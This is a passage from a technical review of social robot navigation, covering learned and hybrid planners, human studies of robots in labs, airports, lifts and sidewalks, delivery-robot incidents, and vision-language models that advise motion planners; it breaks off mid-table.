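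The 80% figure probably overstates how often an ordinary planner behaves well. The measure compares the shapes of paths and ignores speed, so a robot that follows the right line but fails to slow down still passes. One metre is also a generous margin indoors. In the Toyota hallway, the robot's centre could shift by at most 95 centimetres from wall to wall, so a plan to pass on the wrong side would count as compliant. But the measure can also penalise a planner for choosing a different but equally acceptable path, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge.

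Even so, the result suggests that much everyday navigation among people needs no special social rule, and that a robot's reputation depends on a few difficult scenes. Averages over all scenes can hide how a robot performs in those few, whichever method it uses.

Raj and colleagues therefore built a hybrid. The robot follows move_base's plan when a classifier estimates that the plan would match what a person would do, and otherwise uses a network trained by behavioural cloning on the difficult SCAND scenes. They compared the hybrid with move_base alone and with a network trained by cloning on SCAND, using the Jackal at George Mason University and the Spot in Austin. Ten people took part in each scenario and met each controller five times. The table shows their average ratings on questions such as whether the robot made room for them, where higher is better.

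| Robot and scenario | move_base | Cloning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid scored highest in four of the six cases and came within 0.2 points of the best in the other two. Neither of the other two controllers was reliably better than the other. The statistical tests showed that the three controllers differed, but not that the hybrid beat the better of the other two in each case.

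For head-on encounters with a Spot, the ratings conflict with those of Karnan and colleagues, whose participants strongly preferred cloning to move_base. The two teams asked participants different questions and may also have used different kinds of network. Raj and colleagues describe theirs as end-to-end, meaning that it goes directly from sensor readings to actions, whereas the network used by Karnan and colleagues also received move_base's plan. If this difference explains the conflict, the earlier success came partly from a hybrid of cloning and move_base.

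The hybrid also needed new hand-written rules before it could run on a real robot. To stop it from switching rapidly between controllers, Raj and colleagues made it switch only after enough recent time steps gave the same result. If the robot came too close to an obstacle, move_base took control for a fixed time. They adjusted these settings for each robot and location.

### Simulated people

Reinforcement learning requires far more encounters than researchers can stage with real people, so the robot learns from simulated ones. Kretzschmar and colleagues measured how lifelike such simulations are by showing ten people animations of pedestrians' paths and asking whether each came from humans or a machine. The viewers judged 79% of the real human paths to be human, compared with 68% of the paths from the team's own model and 35% of those from the social force model.

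Simulated pedestrians are more clearly bad training partners when they give way too readily, as the ORCA crowd did to an agent that ignored everyone. Looking artificial doesn't by itself prove that they are bad partners.

One workaround is to make simulated people react to one another but not to the robot. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this so that the robot can't get a high reward by forcing everyone to yield. But in this training no one ever makes room for the robot, so it can't learn the cooperation that helped Trautman's robot cross the cafeteria.

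Another approach is to vary the simulated crowd. *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies* (2021) describes training with some pedestrians that follow social forces and others that follow ORCA. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation with Perceived Risk*, Anas, Ong and Malik (2023) trained their robot among obstacles that moved at random speeds in random directions and never cooperated. The robot succeeded in every run in four types of crowd behaviour without further training. This is good evidence that varied training can make a policy robust to unfamiliar movement. However, a success rate doesn't measure whether the robot cut in front of people or kept to the expected side, and the robot can't learn either convention from random obstacles.

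### Situations outside the training data

A learned policy can also fail when the situation differs from its training, even if the people behave normally. Chen and colleagues tested their earlier network, which had learned from encounters between two agents, with both two and four agents. In the closest tenth of encounters, it came within 15 centimetres of another agent when there were two and within 10 centimetres when there were four. In the larger group, it concentrated on the nearest agent and sometimes steered toward a third. For a network trained with up to four agents, also without norm penalties, the corresponding distance fell only from 17 to 16 centimetres.

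Raj and colleagues found the same weakness in imitation. On held-out SCAND recordings, cloning matched human drivers better than move_base did. They then tested both on new recordings of ordinary encounters staged in a laboratory, in which people crossed the robot's path, approached it head-on or walked in front of it. Cloning's performance dropped sharply on these recordings, while move_base's stayed the same.

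Errors in imitation can also compound. Human drivers rarely steer a robot into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation it has seldom or never seen, where it is more likely to make another mistake. In one run with the Jackal, the cloned policy avoided the person but couldn't return to its route, and went so close to the wall that the experimenters had to intervene. In most of its runs, the Jackal either failed to reach its goal or needed someone to prevent a collision.

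### Habits recorded along with norms

A robot that learns by imitation cannot directly distinguish which parts of a demonstration matter to other people. Karnan and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of two SCAND drivers was controlling the robot along the same campus road. Given ten seconds of sensor readings and joystick movements, the classifier was right 74.48% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

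They take this as evidence that there is more than one acceptable way to drive among people. If so, some of what distinguishes the drivers is personal style, and a network trained on both will learn a blend that can be worse than either. If one driver passes a group on the left and another passes it on the right, a network that minimises its average error may aim for the middle. The classifier's accuracy is an imperfect measure of style, though, because it comes from only 16 recordings, four of them used for testing, and differences in the crowd on particular days could have helped.

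Karnan and colleagues also warn that SCAND's demonstrations come from one American city and may contain regional conventions such as keeping right. A robot trained on them would probably keep right in Japan too, where people keep left. *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) adds that nobody knows how differently people treat a robot when its operator is following it. SCAND's drivers walked about two metres behind the robot, so people may have given way to the driver, or worried less about the robot because someone was clearly in charge.

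The same paper describes avoiding this problem by recording people as they walk, with no robot present. Its dataset contains about 100 kilometres of walking, recorded with sensors on a helmet. This method removes the operator, but it can't capture people's reactions to robots, which may differ from their reactions to one another.

### Rewards earned without the intended conduct

Reinforcement learning gives a robot no incentive to do anything that its reward leaves out. Without the norm penalties, Chen and colleagues' policy reached its goals quickly and kept right when meeting others, but it overtook on the wrong side in 63% of cases because its reward did not penalize this. A test of meetings alone would have suggested that the policy had learned the human convention.

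Distance is another example. The reward penalised separations under 20 centimetres, and with the right-handed penalties the closest approach averaged 20 centimetres between two agents and 18 among four. The policy gave people only about as much room as the reward required, whereas the Hertfordshire experiments suggest that people want about 60 centimetres when a robot passes. On the real vehicle, Chen and colleagues compensated by adding a comfort buffer to each pedestrian's measured radius, so the extra room was another hand-coded norm.

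An engineer who notices the problem can increase the required distance or add a penalty, as in conventional planning. But a conventional planner's cost function shows which trade-offs it will make, while the designer of a learned policy may discover an omission only by watching the robot. Developers who fine-tune language models on rewards for following norms face the same difficulty when choosing the reward.

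### Where learned planners stand

The broadest recent comparison favours learning. Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Social robot navigation*, tested three conventional planners and several learned ones in six types of simulated scene. The conventional planners were ORCA, social forces and the dynamic window approach, which compares velocities the robot could reach in the next moment. All three received the full map and everyone's exact position, an advantage real robots don't have.

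The learned planners nevertheless succeeded more often overall. They had fewer collisions in doorways, where the robot and people have to take turns, and did better at intersections and in open spaces. In corridors, the two groups did about equally well. When there were only walls and obstacles to avoid, ORCA succeeded often but was slow, while the learned planners were faster but sometimes ran out of time. The best planner overall was a learned one that predicted people's movements before choosing its own.

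Imitation again did well only in some surroundings. Alyassi and colleagues trained a policy to imitate 35,000 successful runs by another learned planner. It coped with open spaces but struggled in tight ones. The policy still had trouble with unfamiliar situations, even though it had learned from many consistent demonstrations free of human habits.

These results don't establish that learned planners treat people better. The simulated pedestrians followed ORCA or social forces, except in one type of open space, where some of their movements came from recordings. The learned planners had also trained in the benchmark's simulator, with extra training on the scenes where they performed worst. The comparison therefore mostly measures performance under familiar conditions, where Raj and colleagues' cloned policy also looked good.

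The result also depends on which conventional planner the learned methods are compared with. Poddar and colleagues report that one of their earlier planners, which combined constant-velocity prediction with continual replanning, outperformed recent end-to-end learned methods. Alyassi and colleagues included no conventional planner of that type, so their benchmark can't show whether learning beats the strongest hand-built alternative.

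Combining published results can't show which approach is better either, because researchers don't agree on how to test social navigation. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025), which covers work from January 2020 to July 2025, warns that the lack of a standard may lead to contradictory conclusions. On present evidence, learned planners are the better choice in simulated crowds like those they trained in. For robots among real people, the evidence is stronger for a hybrid that uses a conventional planner for ordinary movement and learning for scenes that planner handles badly.

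Some researchers now want to learn the scoring from data as well. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, collected human ratings of 4,402 robot trajectories and trained a model, SN26, to predict them. Its scores are based on people's judgements, which success rates and collision counts leave out. But 96% of the trajectories they compiled were simulated, and the raters had not taken part in the encounters they judged. The researchers also propose using such a metric to train robots. A robot could then learn to satisfy the metric in ways that people would dislike in person, so researchers would still have to ask the people who meet the robot how they feel about it.

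## What people said and did around navigating robots

How people say they felt about meeting a robot doesn't always match how they moved around it. Some researchers have compared the two in laboratories. Others have filmed robots at work in public places, where nobody had agreed to take part in a test.

### Walking with a robot in the laboratory

In the 2019 paper *Effects of Distinct Robot Navigation Strategies on Human Behavior in a Crowded Environment*, Mavrogiannis and colleagues had 105 people walk around a laboratory, three at a time, sharing the space with a moving robot. Either a navigation algorithm (ORCA or Social Momentum) or a human operator controlled the robot.

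The team measured people's acceleration, their unnecessary turning and the tangling of their paths. It also measured time per metre and path efficiency (the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the distance walked), as Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe in their later survey.

These measures can give different impressions of the same walk. Someone who walks 6.3 metres to reach a point 6 metres away has a path efficiency of 0.95, whether or not they stopped halfway to let the robot pass. The stop would show up only in their acceleration and time.

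People near the Social Momentum robot followed smooth, low-acceleration paths, according to a 2022 journal article by Mavrogiannis, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues. They viewed its motion favourably, but their impressions of it and of the robot steered by a person did not differ. The 105 participants, a large sample for this field, took part in groups of three. People in a group react to one another as well as to the robot, so the evidence is weaker than 105 separate encounters would provide.

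Movement and opinion diverged further among the distracted walkers whom Goyal and colleagues studied, whose smoother steps did not come with higher ratings.

### Ranking robots on video

An online study can reach more people at less cost. For *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues filmed a four-legged Spot robot coming around a blind corner and meeting a person head-on in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. In one video, the robot kept to the right, walked at 0.5 metres a second and pointed its arm where it was about to go. Three other videos each changed one of these behaviours, with the robot walking down the middle, moving at 1.3 metres a second or making no gesture.

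The team recruited 200 people and kept the 166 who passed an attention check. These participants ranked the complete version best and the robot in the middle of the hallway worst. Their rankings of the fast robot and the one without gestures did not differ reliably. They also judged the robot in the middle less safe than the fast one. Ikeda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that social norms matter most, even for how safe a robot seems.

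Viewers of the videos may have objected to the lack of room rather than the breach of custom, since a robot 50 centimetres wide in the middle of that hallway leaves only 50 centimetres on either side. A robot that kept to the left would have broken the custom while leaving as much room as one that kept to the right. Participants had also watched people walking on the right before they saw the robot, which reminded them of the norm. The ranking applies only to the chosen settings, and speed might have ranked first if the robot had moved at 2 metres a second.

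A more basic limitation of the videos is that the robot's behaviour could not affect the person's, because the person followed the same walking path in all four. Viewers rated how they would feel "if I were a person in the video", but they didn't have to decide which way to step, and the robot could not hit them. Such ratings can help engineers discard bad designs early, but they can't show whether a pedestrian would stop, hurry or squeeze against the wall.

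### Cleaning robots at an airport

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed people's reactions to two commercial cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, for six hours in three public areas of a large European airport. They chose 40 episodes from the recordings, then transcribed 22 short clips moment by moment. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but passengers and cleaners did much of the work of preventing them.

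In one clip, a robot stops in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. They stop too, because they can't tell whether it is giving way. After a few seconds they start to walk around it, but just then it moves again, toward the mother and child. The mother pulls her child past it almost at a run. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term they first used for self-driving cars. Stopping avoids a collision, but it only works as giving way if the other person understands that they may go.

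Another robot drove toward a gap between the first and second people in a café queue, and the queue opened up to let it through. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side, and the second person moved back to make more room. It then turned away and went around the queue, so the third person had to move too. A record of the robot's path would show a detour around obstacles, but not that people had twice made room that it didn't use.

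The longest disruption was outside a toilet, where eight people were waiting or going in. The robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from the doors. When it headed between a couple and their bags, they snatched the bags out of its way. It eventually stopped in front of the entrance. The robot treated the area like any other floor, whereas a person would have immediately seen why people were standing there and come back later.

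The cleaners also had work to do, sweeping under benches where the robots couldn't reach, sometimes cleaning again where a robot had already been, and driving the machines to and from storage. When passengers leaving a plane trapped one robot at the gate, a supervisor had to drive it away. The cleaners still considered the robots a success and said they saved time. Brown and colleagues accept this, but argue that part of the cleaners' job had become looking after the robots.

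Suppose one robot crosses a hall in 60 seconds and delays 20 passengers by 3 seconds each, while another takes 90 seconds and delays nobody. In a log of the robots' travel times, the first robot is better by 30 seconds. But the passengers lose a minute in total, so if their time counts as much as the robot's, the second robot is better by 30 seconds. The operator may never learn about the passengers' delay, because hardly anyone will complain about losing 3 seconds.

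Bystanders sometimes help robots on purpose. Brown and colleagues cite a study from Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in snow, perhaps because the robots looked cute. A company that counts completed deliveries would record those trips as successes for the robot.

The airport study can't show how common any of this was, because Brown and colleagues deliberately picked revealing clips and followed only two robot models, neither designed for social interaction. Visible cameras may have drawn extra attention to the robots. The researchers didn't interview passengers and inferred frustration from how people moved, though some passengers looked amused.

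### Sharing a lift

These problems are concentrated in lifts, where space is tight and people and robots have to settle who boards first before the doors close. NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes the company's research on delivery robots in a Korean office building. The robots had their own lifts, and the company wanted them to use ordinary ones too.

Researchers watched how people use lifts, ran an online survey and then had people wait for a lift beside a robot that a hidden operator controlled. People liked the robot to wait in a fixed spot, where they could see it and knew what to expect, as long as it could adapt when circumstances changed. They did not always want it to behave like a person.

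The team also designed two signals. To give way, the robot moved slowly backward with pulsing blue lights. To claim priority, it moved slowly forward with an alert sound and a light showing its direction. Most participants understood both. They found the backward movement polite. They thought the forward movement sped things up but was aggressive and justified only in urgent cases. This agrees with the principle that how polite a robot should be depends on context.

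People also read intentions into movements that had none. When the robot turned slightly or paused for safety, some thought it had decided to give way and took back their turn to go. A planner that assumes a safety pause won't affect people's behavior will therefore mispredict what they do next.

In a study in an airport-like setting, a robot signaled for help when something blocked its way. It began with soft beeps and lights, then made clarifying movements, and finally displayed a short written request. People were more willing to step aside than to move someone else's belongings. Sound combined with text worked best, and the movement added little.

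Asking people openly is better than driving up to them until they move, because they know what the request is and can refuse it. But it still shifts work onto them. NAVER LABS Europe gives no participant numbers or effect sizes in this account of its own robots, so the results are better treated as design ideas than as measurements.

### Robots on city sidewalks

Some people can't easily step aside on a sidewalk. On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a delivery robot repeatedly moved into his path. As he accelerated to get around it, the robot stopped and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, includes an explanation from the robot's operator, Serve Robotics. According to the company, a system meant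 to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed someone close by and stopped completely, which the company considers its fail-safe state.

In a statement quoted in KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney also said that the robot backed into him after the collision. Serve's published explanation doesn't mention this. Chaney reported that his scooter had malfunctioned since the collision, and he asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. Serve said it regretted the incident and would make improvements.

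The robot's rule for giving way contributed to the problem. Each time Chaney changed course, the robot moved too and blocked him again, much like the reciprocal dance in a corridor. Stopping was then safe only if the person behind could stop as well. A scooter travelling at 1.5 metres a second, one metre behind a robot that halts, reaches it in two-thirds of a second. A pedestrian might sidestep in that time, but a scooter needs room to turn. An engineer who tests the fail-safe stop only with people on foot could easily miss this danger.

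Chicago's council approved a pilot programme for delivery robots in 2022, and about 100 robots from Serve and Coco Robotics now operate there, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). In a statement quoted by CBS News, the city says it wants to find out whether the robots can replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". That standard is stricter than avoiding collisions and close to how Francis and colleagues define social navigation.

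In December 2025 the city added a category for the robots to 311, its line for residents' complaints. A resident's petition to pause the programme collected complaints from 30 zip codes, most often about obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 a runner filmed several robots blocking a sidewalk.

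These complaints show what annoys people, but not how often it happens. People who sign a petition are not a random sample, and nobody has published how many pedestrians pass a robot without trouble. Coco's figure of more than a million miles of deliveries doesn't measure this either. The company cites it to show that its robots rarely crash into things like bus shelters, but making a pedestrian step into the road causes no visible damage.

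Two sidewalk robots, one run by Serve and one by Coco, crashed into Chicago bus shelters in March 2026. Serve said three sensors had failed at the same moment. Coco blamed poor visibility and a remote operator, who had steered the robot through the shelter. Sidewalk robots commonly rely on such operators, so people partly control how the robots behave in public.

Another bystander, in Hollywood in 2022, enabled a violation by helping a robot that had avoided it by itself. The Serve robot stopped correctly at police tape around a crime scene, but the bystander lifted the tape for it and the remote operator chose to continue, according to dot.LA.

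Local rules have gone in different directions:

| Place | Decision | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | The pilot ends unless the council acts to continue it | May 2027 |
| Chicago's 1st Ward | The alderman refuses any expansion after a public meeting and a survey of residents | early 2026 |
| Culver City, California | The council approves a one-year pilot under service agreements | 10 August 2026 |

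The 1st Ward's decision on sidewalk robots lets existing service continue, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). The Culver City robots typically travel at less than 5 miles an hour, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026). A low speed reduces the harm from a collision, but it doesn't help someone in a wheelchair when a robot blocks the sidewalk.

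### Why tests disagree

Francis and colleagues propose a cycle of testing rather than a single test for all robots. Researchers record robots in everyday settings, search the recordings for frequent or dangerous problems, and recreate those problems as scenarios in a laboratory. Other teams can then run the same scenarios on their own robots and compare results. Francis and colleagues also suggest that most benchmarks combine people's reactions in the real world with tests, in simulation if necessary, that switch off parts of a system to see what each contributes.

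For studies with people, they recommend previously validated questionnaires and procedures that keep participants from knowing which controller is running the robot. Someone should be ready to stop the robot. Researchers should also describe the culture, building, task and kinds of people involved, so that others can judge where the results apply.

Simulation scores depend on how the simulated people behave, and ORCA crowds inflate the scores of assertive robots. For their survey, Mavrogiannis and colleagues ran the same planners in an ORCA crowd and in one that followed the social force model. One planner drove straight ahead and stopped when someone was within 20 centimetres, and another received no sensor data at all. In the ORCA crowd, both reached the goal faster than a robot that used ORCA. In the social-force crowd, the planner that drove straight ahead got stuck once the crowd was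 dense enough, and the one without sensor data collided with people in more than 70% of cases.

Questionnaire results depend on who answers. Participants at the symposium behind Francis and colleagues' paper reported that newcomers forgave a robot's mistakes less readily than robotics researchers did, and that the staff who looked after robots every day were the most forgiving. These reports are anecdotes, though some studies of familiarity with robots have found something similar. If the pattern holds, a company that asks its own employees to rate its robot will get better ratings than it would from passers-by. People may also hold robots to a lower standard than they hold other people, so a good rating may only mean that the robot behaved well for a robot. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) found in *Making Appearances* that people were more lenient when a robot violated a social norm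 than when a person did.

Movement data avoid both problems but don't show why people moved as they did. A pedestrian who keeps well away from a robot may be frightened, polite or curious about what it will do. Someone who walks straight on may trust the robot or may not have seen it. In the airport queue, tracking would have recorded several people stepping back smoothly, but only the video showed that the robot then ignored the space they made.

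People's ratings of robots sometimes agree with how they move around them. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) compares four robot behaviors during an emergency evacuation, with 28 participants. A strategy called Hide, which keeps the robots out of people's way, had the best ratings on most questions, and the participants' tracked movements supported those ratings. Ratings and movements are more likely to agree when the differences between behaviors are this obvious. A robot that blocks an escape route is both unpleasant and hard to walk around, whereas one that turns slightly earlier in a hallway may affect people's steps without their noticing.

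When measures disagree, averaging them into one score hides the reason. It is better to choose the measure that fits the decision. A company deciding whether customers will accept a robot should give ratings a lot of weight. A city that wants sidewalks to stay passable needs to know who had to stop, turn back or leave the kerb, and should count people with wheelchairs and scooters separately. Otherwise, if they make up 2% of pedestrians, a robot that blocks half of them and nobody else would still have a 99% success rate.

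Francis and colleagues' cycle could be used to preserve such cases. The West Hollywood collision could become a standard scenario in which a scooter rider approaches from behind, tries to overtake on one side and then the other, and speeds up just as the robot's safety system triggers a stop. Engineers should first run the scenario with an unoccupied scooter.

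## Vision-language models that advise a conventional planner

Most of the planners described so far work from positions and speeds. They cannot distinguish someone queuing outside a toilet from someone posing for a photograph, since both are standing still, unless an engineer has written a detector for the difference. A vision-language model (VLM) can often distinguish such situations in a camera image. But VLMs are slow and sometimes wrong, so many designers use them only to advise the planner, which still does the steering.

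Cai and colleagues sort these systems by what the model does. It can choose among candidate goals or paths, score the robot's possible behaviours, add semantic information to a map, provide intermediate guidance such as waypoints, or output the action itself.

### One cycle of VLM-Social-Nav

*VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024; journal version January 2025) used a VLM to score a robot's possible movements. The researchers wrote that nobody had previously applied VLMs to social navigation. Their robot was a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled machine with a camera and a laser scanner.

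Each cycle starts with YOLO, a fast object detector, which searches the camera image for people, gestures and doors. If it finds none, the robot relies on its conventional planner and doesn't call the VLM.

If the program finds a person in the image, it sends the image to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, with a short prompt asking how the model would navigate around them. The prompt includes the robot's current heading and speed, along with points of etiquette such as moving to the right when passing someone. The model must choose one of three directions (left, straight or right) and one of four speed instructions (slow down, speed up, constant or stop), so only twelve answers are possible.

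The program then converts the answer into a preferred forward speed, v*, and a preferred turning speed, ω*. For each movement the planner considers, with forward speed v and turning speed ω, it calculates

social cost = w₁ |v − v*| + w₂ |ω − ω*|

total cost = α × goal cost + β × obstacle cost + γ × social cost

The weights w₁, w₂, α, β and γ are set by hand. The social cost measures how far a movement departs from the VLM's advice and includes no separate estimate of anyone's comfort.

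Finally, the planner carries out the movement with the lowest total. Song and colleagues used the dynamic window approach (DWA) for this.

Suppose the robot is driving straight toward someone at 0.28 metres a second and the VLM answers "Move right with slow down". The program converts this into 0.18 metres a second and a right turn of 0.3 radians a second. The table compares three movements. The goal and obstacle costs are invented, and all weights are set to 1.

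| Movement | Goal cost | Obstacle cost | Social cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at 0.28 m/s | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Left at 0.28 m/s | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Right at 0.18 m/s | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The social cost changes the robot's choice from left to right. Without it, the total would be 0.3 for going left and 0.4 for going right. If a cabinet on the right raised the obstacle cost there to 1, the total for going right would be 1.3, and the robot would go left despite the advice. Song and colleagues made the advice a cost because VLMs make mistakes and the team considered it unsafe to rely on one alone.

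### Four encounters with one person

Song and colleagues tested the robot indoors in four scenarios, in which a person approached it head-on, approached head-on while gesturing for it to stop, crossed its path, or came through a narrow doorway. In each scenario, seven participants met each controller three times, for 21 runs per controller. The baselines were DWA without the social cost and a network trained by behavioural cloning on SCAND, the joystick recordings from Austin.

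| Scenario | Measure | Cloning | DWA | DWA with VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Success | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| | Collisions | 43% | 29% | 14% |
| | Rating out of 5 | 2.80 | 3.99 | 4.31 |
| Head-on with stop gesture | Success | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Collisions | 67% | 19% | 0% |
| | Rating out of 5 | 2.23 | 3.38 | 4.28 |
| Crossing | Success | 33% | 90% | 100% |
| | Collisions | 29% | 19% | 5% |
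| | Rating out of 5 | 2.80 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Doorway | Success | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| | Collisions | 38% | 38% | 10% |
| | Rating out of 5 | 2.60 | 3.59 | 4.04 |

On average, the VLM raised DWA's success rate by 27.38 percentage points. But 25 of those points come from the gesture scenario, where success required reacting to the gesture. DWA used only the laser scanner, so it could not recognise gestures. In the other three scenarios, DWA alone failed in only 2 of 63 runs.

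The drop in collisions is better evidence because it appears in all four scenarios. Collisions, counting runs where the experimenters intervened to prevent one, fell from 22 of 84 runs to 6. Most of DWA's collisions happened when it got in someone's way, for example by crossing in front of them.

Each scenario had seven participants, so the smaller differences in ratings could be due to chance. The difference was fairly small in the doorway, where DWA often failed to find a path and froze, which looked to participants much like waiting politely.

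DWA passed people on either side, while the version with the VLM mostly passed on the right. The prompt had told the VLM to pass on the right, so this shows that it could apply a stated norm, but not that it would have come up with the norm itself.

### Choosing a path

A direction and a speed specify only the robot's next move, and Song and colleagues note that "left" or "right" may not be enough when several groups of people are nearby. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model compare whole paths. The planner predicts people's movements over the next 2.4 seconds, finds three to six collision-free routes to the goal and draws them as numbered lines on the camera image. The VLM describes each route in a sentence, chooses one and gives a reason.

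GPT-4o could do this but was too slow, so the team used it to label 4,851 images from SCAND and trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5, on those labels. The smaller model's preferences therefore come from GPT-4o, even though SCAND also records what human drivers did.

The robot moves while it waits for the answer, so the program then finds the current candidate path most similar to the chosen one. A modified version of ORCA sets the velocity and can give the robot more than half the work of avoiding a collision.

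Fang and colleagues staged four scenes with a Spot robot, with three trials each:

- Someone stands on a ladder and wipes a glass wall.
- Two people talk as they walk, with a third person nearby.
- One person photographs another.
- Several people queue at a vending machine.

The robot did not collide with anyone, and it stayed out of the zones the team had defined around each activity. VLM-Social-Nav did almost as well near the ladder. But in the walking scene it blocked a pedestrian when it stopped and turned in front of them, and at the queue it kept turning right until it got stuck.

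The difference seems to come from showing the model a longer stretch of each path. When Fang and colleagues showed their own model only the first 1.2 metres, its choices matched VLM-Social-Nav's in 33 of 37 cases. Conventional motion prediction also kept many socially inappropriate paths from reaching the VLM. In ten other scenes, 39% of the candidate paths cut through a group when the planner made no predictions, compared with 9% when it predicted motion 2.4 seconds ahead.

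Three trials per scene is very few, and nobody rated the robot's behaviour. Fang and colleagues did ask 54 people to choose among paths drawn on pictures, and in most pictures the VLM's top two paths matched the most common human choices. They also report that the VLM can miss the part of a long queue that is out of view because it has no memory, that it can make mistakes when several activities happen at once, and that the best path may not be among the candidates.

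### Scoring objects on a map

*G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed list of paths by having the VLM score the objects around the robot. A score of 5 marks a serious danger, 1 something minor to avoid and 0 something to ignore. A score of −1 marks a person going the robot's way whom it could follow. A new object gets a score of 3 until the VLM has assessed it.

The planner multiplies each score by a stretched bell curve around the object, like the curves engineers use for personal space. A person with a score of 5 gets five times the penalty of a person with a score of 1. A score of −1 turns the penalty into an attraction, so the robot tends to follow that person. If the VLM gives someone a −1 by mistake, a separate obstacle map made from laser readings still marks the space they occupy.

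The VLM also identifies which surfaces the robot may drive on and checks whether the tracked distances and directions of movement look plausible. Meanwhile, a faster program checks the strip of floor the robot will cover in the next 1.5 seconds. If it finds laser points there that don't belong to a known object, it adds a large penalty.

Liao and colleagues ran each method six times in a busy 150-metre campus corridor. A supervisor paused the robot when it was about to hit something or enter an off-limits car park.

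| Method | Average time | Time within 30 cm of an obstacle | Pauses for collisions | Pauses at the car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWA | 392 s | 11.9 s | 2 | 0 |
| Social forces | 352 s | 4.4 s | 3 | 13 |
| CityWalker (trained end to end) | 403 s | 16.6 s | 15 | 9 |
| Fang and colleagues' method | 518 s | 10.2 s | 10 | 11 |
| G2-Nav | 278 s | 6.9 s | 0 | 0 |

G2-Nav was the fastest and the only method that never needed a pause. But the comparison was not a fair test of Fang and colleagues' method, because Liao and colleagues replaced its specially trained model with GPT-5.4 Nano, the general model they used themselves. The measures also covered safety and speed but not the opinions of the people in the corridor.

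### Changing the controller's settings

In *LISN*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to adjust a controller based on social forces. About every ten seconds, or when the user gives a new instruction, the model receives a camera image and chooses a mode. To follow someone, it sets the weight for people to 2.0 and for the goal to 0.5. To go straight to a destination, it sets the goal weight to 1.0. The engineers specified these weights in the prompt, so the model only chooses the mode.

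The model can also call an image program to mark a particular person or area, then assign a penalty that falls with distance from that person or area. When the robot should follow a doctor, the controller switches to a force that pushes the robot away when it is too close and pulls it forward when it falls behind.

In simulated hospital and warehouse tasks, LISN succeeded in 91.3% of runs on average. It did worst, at 67%, when it had to reach a forklift without entering areas marked with yellow lines. A re-created version of VLM-Social-Nav averaged 28% and never succeeded at the task of following a doctor.

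LISN had an advantage over the older system, which lacked its tools for marking people and areas. The instructions also stated most of the rules, so these results provide little evidence about unstated norms.

### Answers that arrive late

Motion control needs about ten updates a second, but VLM-Social-Nav's model took two to three seconds to answer, G2-Nav's took about four in the corridor, and LISN's took seven. Smaller models are faster, but Cai and colleagues report only about 1.5 answers a second even for MAction-SocialNav, a VLM designed to run efficiently on robots.

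G2-Nav's robot, moving at 1 metre a second, and a pedestrian walking toward it at 1.4 metres a second get almost ten metres closer in four seconds. If the program queries the vision-language model about the pedestrian when they are ten metres apart, the answer arrives four seconds later, just as they meet.

A VLM's information about what something is can stay useful much longer than its advice about where to move. LISN's VLM took 7.1 seconds to answer, versus 1.8 for the re-created VLM-Social-Nav, yet only LISN kept up with the doctor. After its VLM identified the doctor, LISN used laser readings to keep the doctor's position on the map current. Its controller needed only about five milliseconds for each update.

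Liao and colleagues tested this by delaying the VLM's answers on recordings from SCAND. With a four-second delay, the system kept 82% of the VLM's benefit, measured by how closely its paths matched the human driver's. Because the test used recordings, a late response couldn't affect what anyone did next.

Cho, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, measured the effect in a simulation where the robot's own movements mattered. Their VLM assesses the ground, the objects, the best heading and the gaps the robot could pass through. While the VLM works on its next answer, faster programs find the same surfaces and objects in the current image. When the robot had to plan from the older image alone, without these updates, its success rate fell from 77.6% to 65.9% and collisions rose from 22.4% to 32.9%.

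Many simulators pause while the model computes, which hides the delay. In *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared a paused simulator with one that kept running. The robots had to follow spoken-style directions through indoor spaces with moving pedestrians.

| System | Success, paused | Success, running | Collisions, paused | Collisions, running |
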